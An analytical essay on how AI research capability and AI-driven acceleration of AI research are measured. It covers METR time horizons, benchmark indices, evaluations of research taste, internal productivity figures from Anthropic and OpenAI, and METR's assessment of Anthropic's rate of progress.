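Forecasters have no direct measure of research skill, so they use broader tests of what AI systems can do. An AI at the intermediate stage would take over whole jobs in a laboratory. This would require at least five things, which existing tests cover unevenly.

- Breadth without retraining: one set of weights has to debug a training run, read a contract and plan a budget. Indices that merge many benchmarks come closest to testing this, and a trial on one organisation's real work adds a little.
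- Long unsupervised work: METR designed its time horizon to measure this.
- Reliability: an assistant saves less time if someone has to check everything it does. METR publishes a second horizon, for 80% success instead of 50%.
- Learning during the job: someone who has spent six months on a project knows things that a newcomer doesn't. No widely used test measures this, and a model starts each of METR's tasks as a newcomer.
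- Judgement about which problem to attack: several tests from 2026 measure parts of this, but most of them hand the model a problem and score what it does next.

### From timing people to a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a person needs to complete it. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a result that a program can score. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. If nobody has tried a task, or nobody has finished it, a researcher estimates the time.

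Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. METR (2026) gives the formula in an analysis of its own modelling choices. It can be rearranged as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one-half when t equals h. The exponent β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is ½.

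A 12-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of a task, not to how long an AI can work alone. The AI usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

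### How fast the horizon grows

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the method, estimated a doubling time of about seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimates after METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
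| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row could hardly have changed much, because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. In the other two rows the doubling time fell by about a fifth, mostly because of the new tasks rather than new AI progress. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new set is better, and it probably is, but the measured pace clearly depends on which tasks are included.

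METR published a further update in November 2026, with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the two recent figures in the right-hand column.

The scores themselves are much less certain than the trend. The table gives 50% horizons with 95% confidence intervals.

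| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

All rows but the last date from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which explains that it is so wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks, and too few long ones were left to show where its ability ended. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those 31. No task was longer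 than 30 hours, which is less than half the interval's upper limit of 66 hours.

A few tasks can change the result a lot. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's account of the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Longer tasks help, but METR has to estimate how long most of them would take a person, and it calculates that one in five of its earlier estimates was wrong by more than a factor of four.

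ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount does not change their growth rate. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could change too, but this possible bias remains untested.

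A steady doubling time need not mean steady progress, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the fast growth since 2024 came in this easier range. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours eighteen months later. More than two of the six doublings between them came below 30 minutes.

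Longer tasks might also become easier for AI at some point. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports a common view that an AI able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. One reader of the essay had come to doubt this, because junior developers who handle multi-week features well don't automatically become good at guiding a large project for a year, which takes different skills. Tasks of 30 hours or less can't settle the question, so forecasters who extrapolate dates from the trend have to assume an answer.

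### Twelve hours at 50%, seventy minutes at 80%

In early 2026, METR put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1 hour 10 minutes for 80%. The 80% figure is oddly low. If failure were equally likely in every minute of a task, the chance of getting through t hours would be 0.5^(t/12), and the 80% horizon would be 12 × log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 3.9 hours. The measured 80% horizon is less than a third of that.

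The table compares this constant risk with the curve that passes through METR's two figures, for which β is about 0.6.

| Task length | Success with constant risk | Success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 93% | 80% |
| 3.9 hours | 80% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 18% | 37% |

On the fitted curve, the model fails more of the short tasks than it would under constant risk and completes more of the very long ones, so length alone is a poor guide to what it can do. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps with the mixed group but not with the tasks the model always fails, and a user often can't tell in advance which tasks it will always fail.

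Part of the gap comes from the curve itself. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the whole fitted curve becomes flatter. METR tested this by changing the record so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. The ratio between the two horizons dropped from about ten to about four, not far from the three that constant risk gives. Errors in the estimated task lengths also flatten the curve.

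The 2025 paper had found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, so the gap seemed to have doubled within a year. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 forum post, noticed that Opus 4.6 was roughly on the old trend at 80% and well above it at 50%. They suspected that noise had inflated the 50% figure, and they reported that some METR staff agreed. The 80% figure is probably the better guide to progress over that period, though it is up to twice as high under METR's alternative curves.

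It is also closer to what unsupervised work requires. A project of ten steps in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, would succeed about one time in nine if nobody caught the mistakes.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even the 80% horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam compared 80% horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own internal use of AI. The benchmark figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are uncertain, because the benchmark figures are extrapolated from a capabilities index and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But we should expect a gap in this direction, because METR had itself found that models do worse on messy tasks and that their performance drops substantially when someone judges the whole result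 instead of running an automatic test.

### Breadth

METR's tasks cover three technical fields. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines 37 benchmarks, by Todd's count in spring 2026. Its statistical model jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI system's ability, so the index can compare systems tested on different benchmarks.

A model's scores can vary widely between fields, which a single overall score doesn't show. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Astra scored 170 on mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 on software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. The software engineering comparison is probably more relevant to a forecast about AI research.

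The choice of benchmarks matters for the same reason. METR inferred from AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, that progress at Anthropic had accelerated. Todd's best guess is that AECI includes more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's index, whose upper range depends more on mathematics. Neither index covers skills for which nobody has built a benchmark.

Epoch AI also tested six models on real tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which by then held the top two places on its index. The tasks came from one research group, which also judged the results, so the test can't establish how the models would do in a hospital or a law firm. It does show that a model can score at the top of the index and still fall short in an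 ordinary research job.

### Choosing experiments

AI research requires deciding which experiments are worth running, and for years nobody could measure this skill separately from coding. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two by dividing the work between two agents. A "Researcher" describes experiments and interprets the results but never writes code for them. A "Coder", always the same model, carries out the experiments. Each run allows 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used to train AI, within five days.

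The eight tasks include selecting training data, training small language models and defending a model against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently been at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and gave them the same Coder and the same budget. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

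The main measure is how much computation a model needs to match the best expert attempt. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. So it probably chooses experiments better than these experts, though the margin could be slight or very large. The standard is also a little low, because the best of about three people is usually not as good as the best of thirty.

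Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But the models' final scores relative to the experts doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period and did not accelerate.

Both trends can be right. In most research of this kind, gains are large in the first few hours and small after that, so a slightly better researcher may reach the expert's final score in half the time and then get only a little further. The multiplier doesn't count any progress beyond the expert's score. The multiplier is the better measure if a laboratory is short of computing power for experiments, as it would be in a software-only explosion. The final score matters more for the later stage, in which AI surpasses top experts.

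TasteVal fixes the problem in advance, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback that are easy to score. Models have done worse in tests that give them less to go on:

- Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models recent papers on language technology and had them propose follow-up experiments and rank them. Of 415 proposals, AI judges considered 194 sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices beat a random pick, but Kanke could not show that they beat simply taking whichever experiment the model had written down first.
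- METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. As Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relates, METR's researchers did not find a single one useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The evaluation-design result is the most relevant of these results to a forecast about AI research, because designing evaluations is part of the job the AI would have to take over.

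Judgement of this kind is hard to score because experts disagree about it. TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic, consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, each labelled with the one that experienced researchers preferred. Its designers looked for cases on which people agree, yet they estimate that a human researcher would match the labels only 77% of the time, so a model as good as the researchers would still be marked wrong on almost a quarter of the pairs.

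### Whether success in mathematics foreshadows AI research

AI has made its most impressive progress in mathematics, and people disagree about what this implies for research in general. In August 2026, Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proving theorems is only one part of the subject. Mathematicians also have to choose which statements are worth proving and sometimes invent new fields, as they did with probability theory in the seventeenth century.

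Ord argues that much of the work in finding a theorem lies in choosing the question. A theorem is a yes-or-no question plus its answer, and the answer is only one bit of information, so nearly all the information in the theorem was already in the question. A machine could not find good questions by trying everything. There are more possible one-line statements than particles in the observable universe, and even a machine that proved each true one in a microsecond would not reach the interesting ones before the stars burned out. Ord said there was "very little evidence either way" on whether AI can find good questions, and no good benchmark for it. Without a benchmark, companies have no obvious way to train AI to do it.

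Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, replied in November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). By then, an OpenAI system had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel accepts Ord's description of what the systems can't yet do but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if AI can solve such a problem without knowing how to pose profound questions, much research may not need that skill.

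Patel thinks this is especially true of AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they value a new concept more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Persistent search through combinations of known ideas is a good way to find such methods. Patel gives the example of the transformer, published in 2017, and cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who believes people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas.

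The scores support Patel where the problem is fixed and the result is quick to check. TasteVal almost exactly matches the situation Patel describes, and the best model beats the experts on it. METR (2026) likewise judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, largely because of its performance on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. But in the same evaluation, METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain about this.

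The analogy is weaker where checking is expensive. A computer can check a formal proof without repeating the search that found it, but a company may have to train a frontier model to find out whether a method works in one. No benchmark that fits on one chip can show whether AI is good at deciding which methods are worth testing that way.

Hall and Myers (2026) have since tested Ord's distinction between posing questions and answering them fairly directly. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, they had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Graders who did not know the proposals' origin compared them with condensed versions of published papers by James Snyder, a leading political scientist. GPT-4's research designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models released in 2026 had better designs than his. The models still mostly lost to Snyder on the value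 of the question itself.

This is the pattern we would expect from Ord's argument, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The human graders did not agree consistently about which questions were better, and Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political science question is a meaningful quantity. The comparison of designs is also weak, because many of Snyder's papers are decades old and the models could use methods developed since.

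Ord's worry also applies less fully to AI research than to mathematics. A laboratory already knows that it wants a more capable model, but it still has to choose among an enormous number of possible ways to build one. Kanke's evidence suggests that AI is good at producing worthwhile candidates but not much good at telling which of them to try first. This weakness hardly matters when each experiment takes an hour on one chip, because a company can run them all, but it matters a great deal when the company must choose which of twenty promising ideas to put into the next big training run.

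## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Benchmarks can't show how much a laboratory gains from an AI that runs experiments well but is worse at choosing them. Measurements from inside the laboratories come closer to showing this, and Anthropic and OpenAI published several in 2026. They range from counts of lines of code, which may have little to do with progress, to the speed at which new models improve, which the self-improvement loop is supposed to increase.

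### Code volume

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The daily amount was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

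Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If no engineer would otherwise have done this work, the fixes were useful but did not save the company four years of labor.

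METR published a calculation by Thomas Kwa of what eight times as much code would imply for research. If each line is as good as before, every model Kwa tried gives a labour uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. In a simplified version, coding and the rest of research have equal weight, so output is proportional to the square root of the product of code and other work. Eight times the code then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. The uplift falls to 2 if each line is worth half as much as before, and disappears if each line is worth an eighth as much.

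Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about quality is hard to check from outside. Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, but not all of them do.

### What staff say about their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. The question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, so the estimate should exclude extra work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible.

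Other polls have given very different numbers. The forum user wunan relays figures from an Anthropic system card, in which heavy users of AI reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports on informal polls from October 2026, in which staff voted with emoji reactions on the company's Slack. On average, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The figures of 2, 4 and 12 shouldn't be read as a trend, because the polls asked different people and a few very high votes can pull a mean far above the median.

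METR has little confidence in surveys of this kind. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it objected to the sample size, coarse questions and framing of a staff survey in the report, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the exact question behind the fourfold figure, say how long people spent answering it, and give the company's own considered estimate, with reasons, instead of leaving readers to interpret a poll.

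### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the total running time of the company's agents was below the hours of human labour in its research organisation until June 2026. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output per human day, but OpenAI measured running time. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full workday to the total even if it produces nothing.

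The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, which would allow more experiments even without better agents.

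People still directed most of the work. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but warned that overall progress was unlikely to keep pace with these measures of activity.

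*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports November figures from OpenAI in which agents' results varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training).

Anthropic reports that the share of its research work led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to over 26% in August. This figure is closer to what forecasters want and bears directly on the intermediate stage, but it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the remaining 74% at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude leads mostly minor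 projects.

An Anthropic experiment provides some evidence of how well Claude leads research. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, roughly ten times the researchers' working hours, and used about $18,000 of computation. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

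Anthropic tested judgement separately, using 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It gave models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, about five months later, the figure was 64%. Because Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, these scores don't show that either model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, though with 129 cases each score has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

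### Controlled trials of developers

None of these figures shows what would have happened without AI. A randomised trial can, because it assigns AI use by chance. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they already knew well. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even after finishing they believed it had cut it by 20%. They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast as they would have without AI but had actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

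If Anthropic's staff made the same error in March 2026, their reported fourfold uplift would actually be about 2.7-fold. wunan also cites the trial as a reason to doubt the earlier self-reports. But the size of the error may be different for Anthropic's staff, because the developers in the trial used much weaker models than Mythos Preview and worked on large projects where they had years of knowledge that the models lacked.

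METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested that AI sped developers up. Developers who returned from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, although both results were statistically compatible with no effect. The true benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted its help with. METR decided to change the experiment's design.

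The trials are good evidence that people misjudge their own speed, but much weaker evidence of how much AI speeds up work at today's AI companies, where the models are far better than those tested and the work includes deciding what to study. Running such a trial on a whole company would be difficult because half of it would have to stop using AI for months.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

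Another approach is to measure how quickly the models improve, regardless of how people work. METR did this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 staff interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. Anthropic invited METR and did not pay it, but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

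The team also saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa explains that the team placed these models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date on which most employees gained access. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On METR's graph, scores rise about 29 points a year after that date, which implies about 15 points a year before.

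That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. If many tasks are about equally hard, a small gain in ability can raise a score a lot, and an index that assumed the tasks varied more in difficulty would overstate the gain.

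The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including the others would probably distort the comparison.

Based on this and evidence they could not publish, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Their estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and they said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

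METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

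If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches Lifland and colleagues' reading of the assessment. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That conclusion is particularly hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

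### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

Doubling progress would require AI to make researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates that the labour uplift may be about 10. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and read only its redacted public version. Her calculation has four steps, each with its own assumption.

1. **AI has doubled the pace of progress.** This treats a doubled slope in AECI as a doubled growth rate of effective compute, and credits AI with the whole increase.
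2. **Better methods are arriving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.** Here Cotra assumes that AI speeds up the discovery of methods but not the growth of training runs. If methods used to supply two-thirds of progress, they must now arrive 2.5 times as fast for the total to double. If they supplied half, they must arrive three times as fast. Because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain, Cotra continues with a range of 2 to 3.
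3. **Labour has increased four- to ninefold.** If labour and computation for experiments matter equally and only labour has sped up, research speed rises with the square root of labour, so the labour uplift has to be the square of 2 to 3.
4. **The uplift today is about 10.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human staff grows no faster than before. AI therefore has to contribute more and more just to hold the new pace. For example, if an uplift of 6.25 was enough at first and each gain now takes 1.6 times as much labour, the uplift has to be 10.

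An uplift of 10 means that researchers get ten days of work done in each calendar day. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain but notes that it agrees surprisingly well with the 12 from the Slack polls. That agreement adds little support because polls of this kind are generally weak evidence. If staff overestimated by as much as the developers in METR's trial, the poll figure would be 8 instead of 12.

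The result also depends on the assumptions. If AI caused 80% of the increase in AECI instead of an exact doubling, steps two and three give an uplift of about 4 to 6. The labour exponent matters even more. If methods have to arrive 2.5 times as fast, the required uplift is 3.7 with an exponent of 0.7 instead of one-half, and 21 with an exponent of 0.3.

METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but Tadepalli argues that growth in research computation explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. If Anthropic had twice as much computation for experiments as its old trend implied, the same 2.5-fold speedup would need a smaller labour uplift, of about 3.1.

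Uncertainty about AECI also affects the answer. The table uses Redwood Research's formula, which has a labour exponent of 0.55, and attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. It omits Cotra's final adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

| Acceleration measured by AECI | Acceleration due to AI | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 2.0 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 3.8 |
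| 2.9 | 2.52 | 8.7 |

METR's benchmark analysis is compatible with an uplift of 1.2, comparable to an ordinary improvement in office software, and with an uplift of 8.7, which would transform the company. The case for an uplift near 10 therefore depends heavily on evidence that outsiders haven't seen.

If the larger estimates are right, though, they are evidence against a very tight computation bottleneck. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and computation, and equal weights on the two, extra labour can at most double research output, so AI labour could not have made methods arrive 2.5 times as fast without extra computation.

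### Other explanations for the faster trend

A change in Anthropic's training methods could also have produced the late-2025 acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes still growing in November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the leading score on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. This coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Almost all of the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's trend steepened by a similar amount about a year later.

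nostalgebraist questions whether AI help explains Anthropic's change, because OpenAI had its own change in 2024, when coding agents were too weak for anyone to credit them with it. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training, but later. Epoch AI had also found that three of four measures of AI capability accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models.

METR partly allows for this, since it accepts that other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Its 80% estimate is about why progress was still fast in October 2026. A new training method could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could have kept it going. But METR's reasons for thinking so are mostly redacted, so nostalgebraist's explanation remains a serious one. Later data could help distinguish the two, because a one-time change of method should leave the pace at about twice the old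 rate, whereas growing help from AI should push it higher.

Part of the trend might also be a one-time jump. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its earlier Opus models, and a larger model can raise the score once without making later progress any faster. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) fits only the largest model family of each period and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matches the data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to affect research raises the slope to 1.69 times the old one. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached about twice the old pace.

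The unreleased models are the best evidence against the claim that there was only a jump. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue for a jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The newer internal models continue the steep trend, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. They do not rule out a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. The starting point also matters, because Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was.

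Hiring is another possible cause. Two of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes mentioned it, and dprkay guesses that the number of people working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. The company was already growing during the earlier period, so hiring can explain a change in pace only if the company began hiring faster or hiring better people.

### Whether the gains reach loosely specified work

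AECI measures gains only on tasks that someone can specify and grade. An AI that got much better at these tasks but no better at choosing projects would still produce a steeper line. Lorica says it is unclear how far METR's findings apply to more complex work. Naam adds that from June to October 2026, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks implied.

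Anthropic replies that AI research rarely depends on sudden insights. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, finding what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already very good at this kind of work. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

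The reply is convincing about the present, because a laboratory can progress faster as long as AI speeds up a large part of the work and people do the rest. It is less convincing about full automation, because Anthropic itself says that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals, and progress will depend more and more on those choices as AI takes over everything else.

### What outsiders can check

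Anthropic said publicly in an August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa describes a private version of the same report that was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

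From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at a doubling of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. The uncertainty range ran from 1.3 to 3, so no measurement could have established whether the company was above or below 2.

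Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction affected them, but readers cannot repeat the analysis. According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to determine exactly how much.

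METR's estimate could still be right despite the secrecy. METR had no payment at stake, controlled its own conclusions and reported the analyses that gave lower figures. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that most public information about the technology and its risks had come from the companies themselves. But someone who doubts the 80% figure cannot test it, and publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter either. METR writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain how to interpret it.

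## Economic and scientific statistics on the later stage

An AI that took over all the research at Anthropic or OpenAI might still lack the knowledge of other fields that the later stage requires. Much of that knowledge comes from experiments. If nobody knows what a new drug does in the human body, someone has to give it to patients and wait. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however intelligent its designer is.

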